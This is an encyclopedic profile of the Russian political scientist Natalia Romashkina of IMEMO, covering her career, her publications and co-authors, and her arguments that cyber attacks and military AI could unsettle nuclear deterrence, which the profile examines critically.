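# Natalia Romashkina: career and research on information security at IMEMO

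## Education, degrees and posts

Natalia Petrovna Romashkina (Наталия Петровна Ромашкина, in some publications Nataliya) is a Russian political scientist who studies how digital technology affects international security and nuclear deterrence. She works in Moscow at IMEMO, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. She has led its Information Security Problems Group, and IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* page lists only one other member, Victor Mizin. In the 2000s she wrote about nuclear proliferation and the balance of strategic weapons. Computers later became her main subject, and much of her work since then connects the two subjects.

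Her career can be traced back to 2004, when she spent a short time at a security-studies center in Germany. Little is documented about the years before that. No reliable public source gives her university, her first specialty, the title or year of her dissertation, or the date IMEMO set up the group.

### The institute and its security center

IMEMO dates from 1956. It succeeded the Institute of World Economy and Politics, which existed from 1925 to 1948 under the academician E. S. Varga, according to *Institute of World Economy and International Relations RAS, Russia*, an entry in the Russian mathematics database Math-Net.Ru. IMEMO studies economics at least as much as war and peace. In March 2026, for instance, it announced a report on Britain's economy and party politics, and a journal issue on cross-border payments, investment under sanctions and Russian resource policy.

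The institute's Center for International Security handles military questions. Its head is Alexei Arbatov, who specializes in global security, arms control and military doctrine, according to the profile *Arbatov, Alexey G* from PIR Center, a Moscow organization that works on nuclear non-proliferation. PIR Center also reports that he took over the Center for International Security in 1994. Before that, he served on the Soviet delegation that negotiated START I, a treaty reducing American and Soviet strategic arms. Romashkina thus works at a place with a long tradition in nuclear arms control, where information security is a newer and much smaller field.

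The Center's structure is relevant to what post Romashkina now holds. *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey that IMEMO produces with MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, lists the posts of its eleven authors, including Romashkina, in enough detail to show most of that structure. The Center has a section for strategic analysis and forecasting, another for military-political analysis, a department for military-economic research, and a Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies. Andrei Zagorski has headed the disarmament department since 2011, according to IMEMO's *Andrei Zagorski* page. The web address of the Information Security Problems Group places it in that department, which would make Zagorski her superior as well as her co-editor on some of the group's books.

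### The candidate degree

Romashkina is a Candidate of Sciences in political science. Russia has two research degrees where most Western countries have one. A scholar first becomes a Candidate of Sciences and may later defend a second, larger dissertation to become a Doctor of Sciences. English texts usually translate the first degree as PhD. This is consistent with the international classification of education, which puts the Candidate at level 8, "doctoral or equivalent", according to a note on HSE University's profile of an unrelated economist, *Natalia Kogutovskaya*.

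The author note to Romashkina (2007), in *North Korea and Iran's Nuclear Programs as Instability Factors*, says that she "holds a doctor degree (Ph.D.)" in political sciences, and the title page has "Dr." before her name. This could be mistaken for the higher Russian degree, Doctor of Sciences. It almost certainly means the candidate degree, because IMEMO, her own later books and the *Strategic Review* of 2026 still call her a Candidate. The candidate degree has not held people back at the Center. Of the eleven authors whom Bogdanov and colleagues list, seven are Candidates, including Zagorski and two heads of sections, and only one is a Doctor of Sciences.

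### International information security and strategic stability

Two terms run through nearly everything she has written in the past decade, and each has a narrow and a wide reading.

"International information security" is the Russian diplomatic term for protecting states from hostile uses of information and communication technologies (ICT). Western officials more often say "cybersecurity", by which they usually mean protection from attacks on computers and networks, such as malicious code in a power company's control system. The Russian term also covers hostile content in what people read and watch.

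In his foreword to *Information Technologies and International Security* (2023), by Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, Arbatov explains the political reason for the difference. He writes that Russia, China and the states that side with them see the main danger in foreign influence on their public opinion: the spread of "alternative information", the growth of opposition movements and the preparation of "color revolutions". The United States and its allies stress freedom of information and want rules only for military and political uses of the technology. Within those uses, they also try to distinguish illegal attacks from legitimate self-defense. The description is frank for a book from a Russian state institute, since Arbatov names protecting governments from domestic opposition as a motive. Because of this difference, two governments can both call for "information security" and want different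 treaties.

The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear theory. In its narrow sense, it means that nuclear powers have no strong incentive to strike first. If each side's weapons and command systems can survive a surprise attack, the attacker will still suffer retaliation and gains little by striking early. A side that fears it could lose its forces in a first strike has a reason to fire while it still can.

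Wider definitions of strategic stability cover relations between states as well as their arsenals. For example, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the same Center who has written several works with Romashkina, describes it in *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* ("30+ years of strategic stability", 2021) as a quality of military-political relations in which large-scale armed conflict between great powers is least possible. He adds that the term also refers to the material state of the strategic forces of two countries and perhaps, in future, of more.

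Romashkina's early use of the term "strategic stability" was also broad. In 2007 she argued that deterrence, parity and strategic stability were ideas from an age of two superpowers and needed thorough reconsideration. Russia and the United States were planning deep cuts, while other nuclear states kept or enlarged their arsenals. Each of the two might therefore end up with forces no stronger than those of all the other nuclear states combined. She called this "nuclear and missile multipolarity". Her program for studying stability under these conditions included forecasts of which countries would hold nuclear weapons and missiles between 2015 and 2020, and an analysis of how large-scale terrorism could affect the military balance. This broad reading leaves room for new dangers, so a scholar who had already included terrorism could later add computer attacks. But a term that covers every source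 of tension between great powers is less useful for judging whether a particular weapon makes a first strike more tempting.

### From proliferation to information security

In October 2004 Romashkina spent almost three weeks as a visiting scholar at the George C. Marshall European Center for Security Studies in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, which the American and German governments jointly support. The center considered her its first visiting scholar. She also attended its course "Leaders in the 21st Century" that year. The center later led and funded the research project that produced her paper on North Korea and Iran.

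The biographical note to that paper is the fullest early record of her career. By September 2007 Romashkina was working in IMEMO's Center for International Security. She was also a professor at the Academy of Military Sciences, a Russian body separate from the Russian Academy of Sciences, and an adviser to the Defense Committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Her stated interests were strategy, the military aspects of security and "military political science". It is unclear when she joined IMEMO or how long she worked for the Duma committee, a role missing from her later author notes.

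The headings of the 2007 paper cover nuclear policy, nuclear capabilities and missile technology in two countries, and the 2008 monograph was about strategic stability. Nothing in Romashkina's record to that point suggested a move into information security. The earliest trace of the Information Security Problems Group is a 2015 volume on threats to information security in crises and conflicts, which she and colleagues credited to the group eight years later. Because of that gap, the credit is good evidence that the group existed by about 2015, but only weak evidence for a more exact date. She therefore added information security to her work at some point between 2008 and 2015, and no published account by her explains the change.

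Her leadership of the group is easier to trace. It appears in the author note to the 2023 book and in two notices on IMEMO's website: *Natalia Romashkina's Report at the RMCS Roundtable* (2022), about a talk to an online meeting run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the “International Affairs” magazine* (2024). The *Natalia Romashkina* profile from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, calls the unit a "department", which overstates its size. Even a neighboring unit within the disarmament department is larger, with five names on IMEMO's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation* page. The group has relied on people from outside it. Her two co-authors in 2023 were Alexey Markov, who taught at the Bauman technical university in Moscow, and Stefanovich, who worked elsewhere in the Center.

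### Professor and corresponding member

IMEMO and the Russian International Affairs Council both call Romashkina "Professor" without naming an institution. In Russia the title can refer to a university post or to an academic rank that the holder keeps, and it is unclear which they mean. Only the 2007 note ties the title to an institution, the Academy of Military Sciences, and this is the most likely origin of the later usage. A candidate degree does not rule out a university professorship. HSE University mentions that the degree opens the way to associate professor, but Zagorski and another Candidate at the Center, Sergey Oznobishchev, are both professors at MGIMO.

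Romashkina is also a corresponding member, the grade below full member, of the Academy of Military Sciences. This academy is separate from the Russian Academy of Sciences, to which IMEMO belongs. She was presumably elected after 2007, since the Marshall Center note lists only a professorship. The think tank's profile, which lists the membership, is undated but includes an article of hers from June 2020.

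### Teaching

Almost everything public about her teaching comes from a single profile in RePEc, an international database of economics research in which authors register and maintain their own entries. RePEc's *Nataliya Romashkina* profile divides her affiliation among five institutions:

| Institution | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher School of Economics, Faculty of World Economy and International Affairs | 41% |
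| IMEMO | 41% |
| Academy of Military Sciences | 11% |
| National Research Nuclear University (MEPhI) | 4% |
| MGIMO, master's program in management | 3% |

The Higher School of Economics is a large Moscow university, and MEPhI trains many of Russia's nuclear engineers. The percentages in her profile give the Higher School of Economics as much weight as IMEMO, but they describe how her affiliation is divided among institutions and may not match her teaching hours or salary. The profile has no dates, so it doesn't show where she teaches now or whether she held all five affiliations in the same year.

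Her link with the Higher School of Economics was probably more than nominal, because RePEc lists as her home page an address that appears to belong to its world economy faculty. No known course list or university staff page shows what she taught. Her smallest affiliation, with MGIMO, may have ended. Bogdanov and colleagues published their survey with MGIMO's press, and the notes on contributors mention the MGIMO posts of Zagorski, Oznobishchev and Alexander Nikitin, but Romashkina's note mentions no university. This is weak evidence, since a part-time lecturer might well leave out such a post.

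### Her present post

The most recent sources differ on her position at IMEMO. The group's web page, as saved on 2 May 2026, lists her as head. The *Strategic Review*, which went to press on 15 January 2026, lists her as a senior researcher in the Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies and does not mention the group.

Both descriptions can be true. "Senior researcher" is the middle of five grades that appear among the contributors to the *Review*: junior researcher, researcher, senior researcher, lead researcher and principal researcher. Someone of that grade could head a group, and the group is part of the department named in the *Review*. The *Review* also shortens at least one other entry. IMEMO lists Zagorski as head of both the department and its non-proliferation section, but the *Review* includes only the first post.

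Zagorski's entry, however, keeps his more senior title, while Romashkina's would have omitted hers. The editors also did not routinely leave out small units, since Bogdanov and colleagues identify Nikolay Surkov as head of a group in the institute's Center for Middle East Studies. The list could have described Romashkina the same way.

It is also possible that she gave up the headship, or that the group stopped working as a separate unit, and nobody updated the website. The staff list on the group's page has no date, so the copy from May 2026 shows only that the institute had not changed it by then. Her place in the disarmament department is well attested as of January 2026, but her leadership of the group is well attested only until August 2024, the date of the last dated notice that lists her as its head. After that, the only evidence is the group's web page, which may be out of date.

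## Books, articles and co-authors

The only book Romashkina is known to have written alone is *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations*, published in Russian in 2008. At 288 pages, it is more than twice as long as either book she later wrote with colleagues. Its publisher is uncertain because her 2023 book lists Nauchnaya Kniga in the bibliography but Nauka, the traditional press of the Academy of Sciences, in a footnote.

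Romashkina still uses the monograph's definition of strategic stability, which reappears in her 2023 book with colleagues. Under this definition, a military and political system is stable if it avoids large-scale war for a given period despite constant disturbances. Much of her later work identifies new kinds of disturbance.

### The group's volumes

The Information Security Problems Group's 2015 volume on crises and conflicts is 151 pages long and has no editor listed in the 2023 bibliography. Romashkina and Andrei Zagorsky edited a 2016 English volume with almost the same title, which is probably a translation. They also edited a separate Russian book that year on information security in military and political relations between states.

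Zagorsky's subject is European arms control. IMEMO's catalogue lists his articles on the end of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and on the future of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The expertise in information security presumably came from Romashkina and the contributors.

| Year | Book | Romashkina's part | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations* (Russian) | sole author | 288 |
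| 2015 | *Threats to Information Security in Crises and Conflicts of the 21st Century* (Russian) | group volume | 151 |
| 2016 | *Information Security Threats during Crisis and Conflicts of the XXI Century* (English) | editor, with Zagorsky | 133 |
| 2016 | *Problems of Information Security in International Military and Political Relations* (Russian) | editor, with Zagorsky | 183 |
| 2020 | *International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies* (Russian) | author, with Markov and Stefanovich | 98 |
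| 2023 | *Information Technologies and International Security* (English) | author, with Markov and Stefanovich | 111 |

Romashkina continued to write about weapons after she took up information security. In *Информационная безопасность как часть проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Information security as part of the problem of ensuring strategic stability"), Romashkina (2018) noted that many states now expect military confrontation in information space as well as on land, at sea, in the air and in near-earth space. Her greatest worry was the security of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The same journal published her article on American missile defense that year.

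### The 2020 book and its English successor

The 2023 book partly translates and partly updates the 2020 one. It credits two tables and a figure to the earlier book. One of those tables, a list of 39 states with ballistic missiles, includes "Serbia and Montenegro", a country that split in 2006. The list probably comes from Romashkina's work on missile proliferation in the 2000s.

Any material on events after 2020 must be new, including the discussion of the UN decisions of 2021, the crisis in Russian-American relations since 2022, and the American cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. The section on attribution is probably also new, or at least heavily revised, because Markov and Romashkina published a journal article on the subject in December 2022.

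Other parts are older. Markov's chapter dates a June 2018 hacking report to "last year", so he must have written that passage in 2019. Stefanovich's chapter uses the June 2020 world ranking of supercomputers and describes an American naval computer, due around the end of that year, as a future purchase.

According to the title page, Romashkina wrote chapter 1, on the UN and information security, and section 4.1, on strategic stability. Markov wrote chapter 2, on flaws in software, and section 4.3, on attribution. Stefanovich wrote chapter 3, on supercomputers, and section 4.2, on digital technology and nuclear deterrence. The introduction and conclusion are unsigned. Readers who cite the book for Romashkina's view of nuclear deterrence may therefore be citing Stefanovich's.

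### Markov on software flaws

Alexey Markov, the Bauman university professor, is an engineer and a Doctor of Technical Sciences. He has published on Stuxnet-type malware, the certification of security products and attacks through software suppliers.

In chapter 2 Markov argues that diplomats have concentrated on responding to computer attacks and cleaning up after them, and have neglected the phase in which attackers look for flaws. He defines a defect as an error in the design or writing of a program. It becomes a vulnerability if someone can use it to breach security, and a threat if that breach could harm a particular system or its data. Risk is usually the possible damage multiplied by the probability that the threat comes true. Markov prefers prevention because removing a defect also removes the vulnerability, threat and risk that follow from it.

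The defects are hard to find. Markov gives the example of a trivial function that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. It has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and checking one pair per second would take about 585 billion years. (The English edition mistakenly says 584.9 trillion.) Operating systems contain tens of millions of logical steps.

One of Markov's two remedies is better management at software companies. He reports that testing laboratories found fewer vulnerabilities in products from companies with more mature development processes, though he gives no sample size. He also cites Microsoft, which reported a drop of more than 80% after it introduced a secure development process. Companies also have to watch their suppliers. In the ShadowHammer operation, attackers planted malware in a legitimate update program from the computer maker ASUS and aimed it at a list of more than 600 network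 adapters.

Markov's other, more contentious remedy is to let outside inspectors read a program's source code before certifying it. A programmer can hide malicious code that runs only after a very rare combination of inputs, and tests that observe the program from outside will almost never trigger it. Governments and companies resist such inspections because they fear that inspectors will steal designs or pass on the flaws they find. Markov's answer is a "clean room", where inspectors work on the developer's premises, on an isolated machine and under the developer's security staff, and take no data away without permission. If they find a flaw, the developer either fixes it or blocks the report and goes without the certificate.

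This protects a company's designs reasonably well. It is less reassuring to a rival government, because a foreign inspector can still remember a flaw. Markov's evidence also comes largely from testing laboratories, which would gain work from the rule he proposes. His proposal does have precedents. Microsoft has opened its source code for inspection in more than 30 countries, including Russia, and the Russian company Kaspersky Lab offered to do the same for the United States.

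He asks the UN for much smaller changes. He would reword two of the 13 voluntary rules of state behavior that the General Assembly recommended in 2018. The rule on supply chains would cover suppliers as well as end users, and services as well as products. The rule on reporting vulnerabilities would also require states to deal with the resulting threats in good time. He does not mention access to source code in either change.

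### Stefanovich on supercomputers

Dmitry Stefanovich, a specialist in strategic weapons, has published more abroad than Romashkina. His work includes a chapter on artificial intelligence in Russian strategic weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and an article with two co-authors on remote monitoring of arms limits for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

His chapter treats computing power as a military resource. States that no longer test nuclear weapons use supercomputers to maintain and modernize their arsenals, design weapons with fewer field tests, and forecast weather for their armed forces. A research institute of the Russian Defense Ministry, for example, models how a blast wave would affect a mobile missile launcher. Stefanovich learned about that institute's computer from its stand at a Moscow arms fair in 2020.

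In the ranking he used, Russia had two of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 226 for China and 113 for the United States. The faster of the two, built for a subsidiary of Sberbank, reached about 6.7 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Japan's Fugaku, then the fastest in the world, reached 415.5. Russia's real position could be better than its ranking, because the list included no Russian military machines and the nuclear weapons center at Sarov does not regularly publish figures for its own.

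Stefanovich proposes the term "supercomputer security" for protecting a state against another's decisive lead in supercomputing. According to the book's introduction, such a lead could cause a war because the country that is behind might start a conflict before its position worsened, or the leader might strike to make its advantage permanent. Neither the introduction nor the chapter gives a case of this happening or nearly happening. A gap in simulation capacity is also hard to see from outside, as the secrecy at Sarov shows, so it is unlikely to trigger an attack. The more modest practical advice is that Russia should keep building its own supercomputers from both imported and domestic parts and enter its defense machines in the national ranking.

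### Sovereignty and China

Romashkina published two articles on information sovereignty in 2019. One, *Проблема информационного суверенитета России в условиях нового стратегического противоборства* ("The problem of Russia's information sovereignty in a new strategic confrontation"), appeared in the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences. The other has a very similar title and appeared in *Информационные войны* ("Information Wars"). IMEMO's catalogue has no abstract for the first article.

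In the 2023 book, her section on Russia's domestic problems covers the same subject. She objects that browsers, search engines, social networks and operating systems are outside Russian control, and she wants the state to have a complete technological chain "from the processor to the final software". She also wants Russia to adopt an information security strategy with targets, stages and funding, since its existing doctrine sets out only general principles.

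Her co-authors' chapters suggest that chain is far off and has drawbacks. Stefanovich reports that every supercomputer in the ranking for Russia and its neighbors used Intel processors. The first supercomputer built on Russian processors, in 2019, reached 75 teraflops, less than a five-thousandth of Fugaku's speed. Markov accepts that import substitution and blacklists may be justified in some political conditions, but he thinks they don't help security because they keep countries from working together against criminal hackers. The book does not resolve this disagreement.

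China is the only other country whose overall information policy she has written articles about. In 2019 she and V. G. Zadremailova wrote about how China counters threats to information security. In 2023 she and V. Chumanskaya wrote about sovereignty in information space and the "common tasks" of Russia and China, a title that suggests a joint program more than a comparison. Little is known about either co-author, or about O. V. Peresypkina, who wrote with Romashkina about information and psychological influence during the crisis in Ukraine. IMEMO's catalogue usually gives full first names for its own staff and only initials for outsiders, so Chumanskaya and Peresypkina probably worked elsewhere.

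### Satellites in wartime

Since 2022 Romashkina has written more about satellites than about any other subject. In *Космос как часть глобального информационного пространства в период военных действий* ("Space as part of the global information space during hostilities", 2022), she classified military satellites by function and concluded that the number and quality of a country's satellites are now among the most important indicators of its power.

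According to a later article, *Спутниковые системы США* ("US satellite systems", 2024), the United States owned 63% of the roughly 6,000 satellites in orbit in 2022, China 10% and Russia about 3%. Romashkina writes that countries formally outside the war in Ukraine pass satellite intelligence to the Ukrainian army, which uses it to find Russian troops and equipment. She asks whether international law permits this, and whether it amounts to taking part in the fighting or to a use of force.

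These are real legal questions, and NATO governments openly acknowledge supplying the intelligence. But her evidence for its scale is a statement by Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, that more than 70 military and 200 civilian satellites were tracking Russian units. Some of her other material is weak. She takes her definition of a reconnaissance satellite from two general online encyclopedias, and most of the NASA missions in her long table are environmental, including a satellite that studies plankton. Her subject is also broad. The article's section on "space cyberthreats" opens with photographs of troop positions, which many Western writers would call intelligence support rather than a cyberthreat.

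Counting her publications would overstate how much separate research she has done on satellites. The abstract of her 2023 conference paper, *Спутниковые информационные технологии в период кризиса* ("Satellite information technologies in a crisis"), closely follows that of the 2022 article. She published at least three more articles on satellites in 2023 and 2024, including one about control systems that use artificial intelligence. The 2023 bibliography lists her 2019 conference paper on new technologies twice, in Russian and in English.

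### The chapter in the SIPRI supplement

Pavel Karasev, not Romashkina, wrote the chapter on cyberwarfare in *Russia* (2022), IMEMO's supplement to the Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook 2021, according to the contents page. She is also not among the authors thanked in the foreword. Zagorsky co-wrote the opening chapter, on Ukraine.

Karasev works on much the same questions. He was a senior researcher at IMEMO when he published *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020) in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, and he later wrote with Stefanovich on protecting critical infrastructure. The staff page of Romashkina's group does not list him, so IMEMO's research on computer attacks and nuclear stability extends beyond her group. The institute also chose someone else to cover cyberwarfare in a volume for foreign readers.

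### Reviews and citations

The only substantial public review of her recent work is PIR Center's *United Nations VS Hackers* (2024), which covers the 2023 book. The reviewer, who signs only as "ET", praises the book's clear account of attacks and countermeasures, its tables and its attention to the vulnerability of strategic weapons. The review contains no criticism, and several sentences repeat the book's abstract almost word for word. Much of the praise is for material in Markov's chapter, including its "up-to-date statistics" on software vulnerabilities, although parts of that chapter date from 2019.

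The book also lists two specialists who reviewed it before publication, N. I. Turko and S. A. Petrenko. Its bibliography includes work by both, which is common in a small field but makes their approval weaker evidence of how independent readers judged the book.

According to IMEMO's catalogue, the 2023 book is in the Russian Science Citation Index, a national database of Russian publications and their citations. Being listed doesn't mean the book has been cited, and the catalogue gives no citation count. There is no reliable total for her work as a whole either. Most of her articles are in Russian, which limits their readership abroad. Apart from the English books, her few publications for an American audience include an article on digital technology and strategic stability in a report on military dialogue by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. IMEMO announced it in *Article by Natalia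 Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report*.

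## How digital technology and AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence, in her account

In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, *Strategic Instability in the ICT Era*, Romashkina observed that warheads, missiles and the systems that guide and command them increasingly depend on complex software. Every nuclear power is modernizing these systems, and each new program is a possible target. She worried most, as she had in 2018, about command and control, meaning the people, communications and computers through which nuclear forces receive and carry out orders.

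Romashkina gives her fullest account in section 4.1 of her 2023 book with colleagues, a section she wrote alone. Hostile use of ICT could feed false data into an early-warning system, the satellites and radars that watch for enemy missiles. It could also cut communications with missile crews, cause a launch or block one. Even without other damage, it could make leaders doubt that their own systems work.

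A country has more reason to strike first if it thinks it can paralyze its enemy's missiles through their computers, and more reason to fire early if it fears the same could happen to its own. In 2019 Romashkina noted growing interest in "left of launch" methods, which aim to stop missiles before they take off.

Romashkina also expects an effect on arms control. A government that no longer trusts its arsenal might agree to reduce it, but she thinks it would more likely buy better-protected weapons, or more of them, and start a new arms race. For now, she considers it a purely theoretical question whether states should use nuclear threats to deter computer attacks on power grids, armed forces and other vital systems.

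Romashkina thinks computer attacks could also shorten a crisis by leaving fewer steps between a dispute and a war. In a traditional confrontation, leaders pass through several stages before war, and at each stage they can send signals and bargain. An attack on communications makes those signals harder to send and read. She also thinks one side may be tempted to try to win before the other can retaliate.

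### From a false warning to a decision

Romashkina most fears an "erroneously authorized" launch, in which everyone in the chain of command follows the rules and the order is genuine, but the information behind it is false.

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and an intruder corrupts the data in one country's early-warning system so that it shows missiles on the way when none have been launched. The duty officers are the first people who can stop the error. They can check whether radars confirm what the satellites show, and ask whether an enemy would really start a nuclear war this way. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did this in September 1983, when he judged a satellite report of a few American missiles to be a false alarm.

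If the officers pass the warning on, senior commanders face the same question with less time. The connection to a radar station may also have failed. This could be an ordinary fault or the start of an attack, and commanders who already distrust their network may assume the worst. The president then has to choose between firing before the missiles arrive and waiting for proof. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the earlier steps have used part of that time. If the president orders a launch, the crews have little reason to question it because the order is valid.

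Waiting is safer for a country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate. In section 4.2 of the same book, Stefanovich writes that Russia and the United States are investing heavily in such forces. But he considers it best for both to keep their intercontinental missiles ready for quick launch, because certain retaliation discourages a first strike. He writes that the two governments believe this benefit outweighs the danger of an accidental launch. However, the readiness that makes retaliation credible also leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. A state could instead allow lower-ranking commanders to launch in case an attack cuts off its leaders, but Stefanovich points out that this increases the number of people who could react to a false alarm.

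### Documented incidents and plausible scenarios

Romashkina writes that both countries have had technical failures and human errors that could have provoked a launch. She gives no examples, but the claim is well founded. Besides the 1983 alarm, the American warning center mistook a training scenario for a real attack in 1979. People caught both false warnings, but neither involved a hostile intruder, so these cases don't show how well people would cope with a false warning that an enemy had designed to convince them.

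Her one specific example of hostile interference with a military system is weak. She writes that in June 2018 the security company Symantec found malicious code in a US military satellite's software that could be used to change the satellite's orbit and intercept data. Her source is a Russian news report whose headline describes an attack on satellite operators in the United States and Asia. Breaking into an operator's computers is different from taking control of a military satellite.

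Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, is better evidence. Markov discusses it in section 4.3 and notes that the operation is usually attributed to American and Israeli groups. Stuxnet shows that malicious code can do physical damage at a well-guarded nuclear site. But its target was an enrichment plant with no link to the command of nuclear weapons, and Markov exaggerates when he writes that the operation suspended Iran's nuclear program.

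Her central claims therefore remain scenarios. No publicly known computer attack has produced a false nuclear warning, blocked a launch or led a president to doubt the country's nuclear forces. Secrecy may hide some cases, and waiting for a disaster before taking the danger seriously would be foolish. Still, Romashkina provides no way to estimate how likely any of these events is, although she calls for quantitative measures of strategic stability.

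Romashkina's own confidence also varies. In 2019 she called the influence of ICT on nuclear decisions the most serious threat of the day, "not in theory but in fact". In the 2023 book, she describes false information that leads to a launch as the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". She may not have changed her mind, because parts of the book's section 4.1 are older than the book itself. In one passage, for example, she still expects Russia's missile forces to become fully digital by 2020.

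The 2019 article also goes too far in attributing every destabilizing factor to the development of ICT. Her list includes the American withdrawal from two arms treaties and the introduction of low-yield nuclear weapons, both of which have other causes. In 2023 she made the more defensible claim that ICT makes such problems worse.

She suggests one technical defense, quantum cryptography, in which two users exchange encryption keys through particles such as photons. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, and the users notice the extra noise. This could protect a communication line, but it would not help if the false data came from a corrupted sensor or computer at one end. Romashkina is wrong to call it the only encryption with strictly proven strength, since mathematicians proved the security of the one-time pad, a much older method, in the 1940s.

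### Identifying the attacker

In her discussion of "false flag" operations, in which attackers leave misleading traces, Romashkina warns that a state may blame the wrong country for a computer attack and retaliate against that country. During a crisis between Russia and the United States, a third party could break into a Russian military network and make the intrusion look American. The book's joint introduction adds that states have not agreed on how to identify culprits or when a computer attack counts as an armed attack.

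Stefanovich quotes Russia's 2020 deterrence policy, which allowed for nuclear use after an attack on critical government or military sites that would undermine nuclear retaliation. He reports broad agreement among Russian experts that this includes computer attacks. The 2018 American nuclear review also treated attacks on nuclear command and warning systems as strategic attacks. Nearly identical software can be used for spying or sabotage, so a country that finds an intruder in its nuclear network may not know who sent it or why.

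Governments have already answered computer attacks with force. The book cites an Israeli strike in May 2019 on the source of a computer attack from Gaza. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire at the time, so the strike is weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would behave.

Most of the book's material on attribution comes from Markov's section 4.3. Romashkina shares responsibility for at least part of the research, though it is unclear which arguments are hers. She and Markov wrote their 2022 article on the subject together, and section 4.3 refers to "the authors" in the plural.

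Markov treats where an attack came from and how it worked as technical questions, and who is responsible as a legal one. He rates technical findings as highly reliable and legal findings as much less so. An investigator may trace an attack to a computer in one country, but that country's government can deny any connection with the hackers or say that the attack only passed through its territory.

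He describes two ways to organize an investigation. In the "Q model" of the scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, investigators ask how an attack worked, how the attackers organized it and what they wanted, and return to these questions as evidence comes in. They then decide what to publish. In the other method, MICTIC, separate teams examine six kinds of evidence:

- the malware itself
- the infrastructure behind the attack
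- the servers that controlled it
- technical traces left by the developers
- information from intelligence sources
- who benefits

Both methods suit investigations after the event. They are of little use to a president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning. A force that does not have to launch immediately is better protection in that situation.

Markov's political conclusion is that attribution mainly serves the interests of the United States and its allies. He reports that American organizations publish 90% of public attribution reports, and that MITRE, an American non-profit, has profiled 130 hacker groups, none of them funded by the United States or its allies. This is good evidence of selective coverage, but it does not show that the published accusations are false.

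His examples of baseless accusations are also poorly supported. He writes that an accusation against Russia over an attack on Austria's foreign ministry was later dismissed, but the headline of the article he cites only announces the end of the attack. He also claims that American officials admitted having no evidence of Russian computer attacks affecting US elections, citing an official statement about the impact of foreign interference, which is a separate question from whether Russia interfered.

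### The loss of fear

Romashkina also describes a psychological danger alongside the technical ones. In the 2023 book, she writes that society and political elites are losing their fear of nuclear war, which could make leaders more willing to use weapons, including nuclear ones. In 2019 she had attributed this attitude specifically to the West. She was most alarmed by the belief that a country could fight and win a "small" nuclear war.

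Romashkina partly blames the spread of this belief on ICT, which lets propagandists reach huge audiences quickly and cheaply. The mechanism is plausible, but her source in the book is an essay by the Russian foreign-policy analyst Dmitri Trenin, and she cites no polls or studies of leaders' attitudes. The point matters to her argument because a leader who dreads nuclear war will look harder for reasons to doubt a warning.

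### Artificial intelligence

AI was a minor topic in Romashkina's earlier work on deterrence. In the 2019 article and in section 4.1 of the book, she mentions it briefly, alongside robotic weapons and other automated systems, as something an enemy could attack through ICT. The book's joint conclusion lists AI as one of the six factors that most affect the vulnerability of nuclear forces. The others are contact with public networks, the location of forces on duty, hardware, operators' skill and the "human factor".

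She and Stefanovich wrote the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Military Affairs* in the 2026 survey by Bogdanov and colleagues. The chapter doesn't indicate who wrote which part. Stefanovich had already written more about AI in nuclear forces than Romashkina had, so the nuclear part may not mainly reflect her thinking.

The two authors define AI as a field of research that develops models and devices to simulate and replace human intellectual activity, together with the practical use of the results. This definition could cover almost any automation, and their examples are just as broad. The examples include two tracked vehicles, the American MUTT and the THeMIS, which the authors describe as remote-controlled. They list the THeMIS as German, though it is an Estonian design that Germany supplied to Ukraine. They do not discuss large language models.

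Ukrainian drones with a small computer called Skynode S use computer vision to continue an attack when jamming cuts off satellite navigation and radio. In a swarm, each drone follows simple rules and shares information with the rest, which produces complex group behavior. The American Project Maven analyzes drone video, and Russia's Andromeda-D command system processes data from many sources. Romashkina and Stefanovich expect such systems to speed up decisions, reduce the effect of human mistakes and free soldiers for other work.

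Their main example of the risks is the Gospel, an Israeli system that has proposed targets in Gaza since 2023. They cite estimates of 3,000 to 15,000 targets a month, with an officer making the final decision on each strike. At the higher figure, officers working around the clock would have to review a target about every three minutes. They reasonably doubt that people can check so many proposals and assess the danger to civilians.

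Their use of casualty figures is less careful. They write that more than 50,000 civilians had died in Gaza by May 2025, but the headline they cite gives a total for all deaths. They also accept that Israel did not rely only on the Gospel to choose its targets, so the total can't show how often the system was wrong.

In the chapter, Romashkina and Stefanovich are more optimistic about nuclear forces than Romashkina was in her earlier work. They expect AI to improve missile warning, make command systems more resilient, choose safer patrol routes for submarines and mobile launchers, plan strikes and organize supplies. The greatest danger they see is that AI could help an enemy find nuclear forces in real time, using data from large groups of satellites. They say the enemy would also need weapons that can reach those forces quickly, possibly drones hidden near their targets. Ukraine attacked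 Russian bomber bases this way in June 2025, but Romashkina and Stefanovich describe the weapons as remotely controlled and do not show that AI made the attack possible.

AI could also help the defender. Better analysis of intelligence would make a surprise attack harder to prepare in secret, and well-planned patrols would make nuclear forces harder to find. Romashkina and Stefanovich conclude that AI could strengthen deterrence if states introduce it carefully and cooperate internationally, or accept some international oversight. But they write that nobody can yet clearly judge its overall effect. They mainly recommend that governments stop adding AI to military systems piecemeal, without assessing the consequences.

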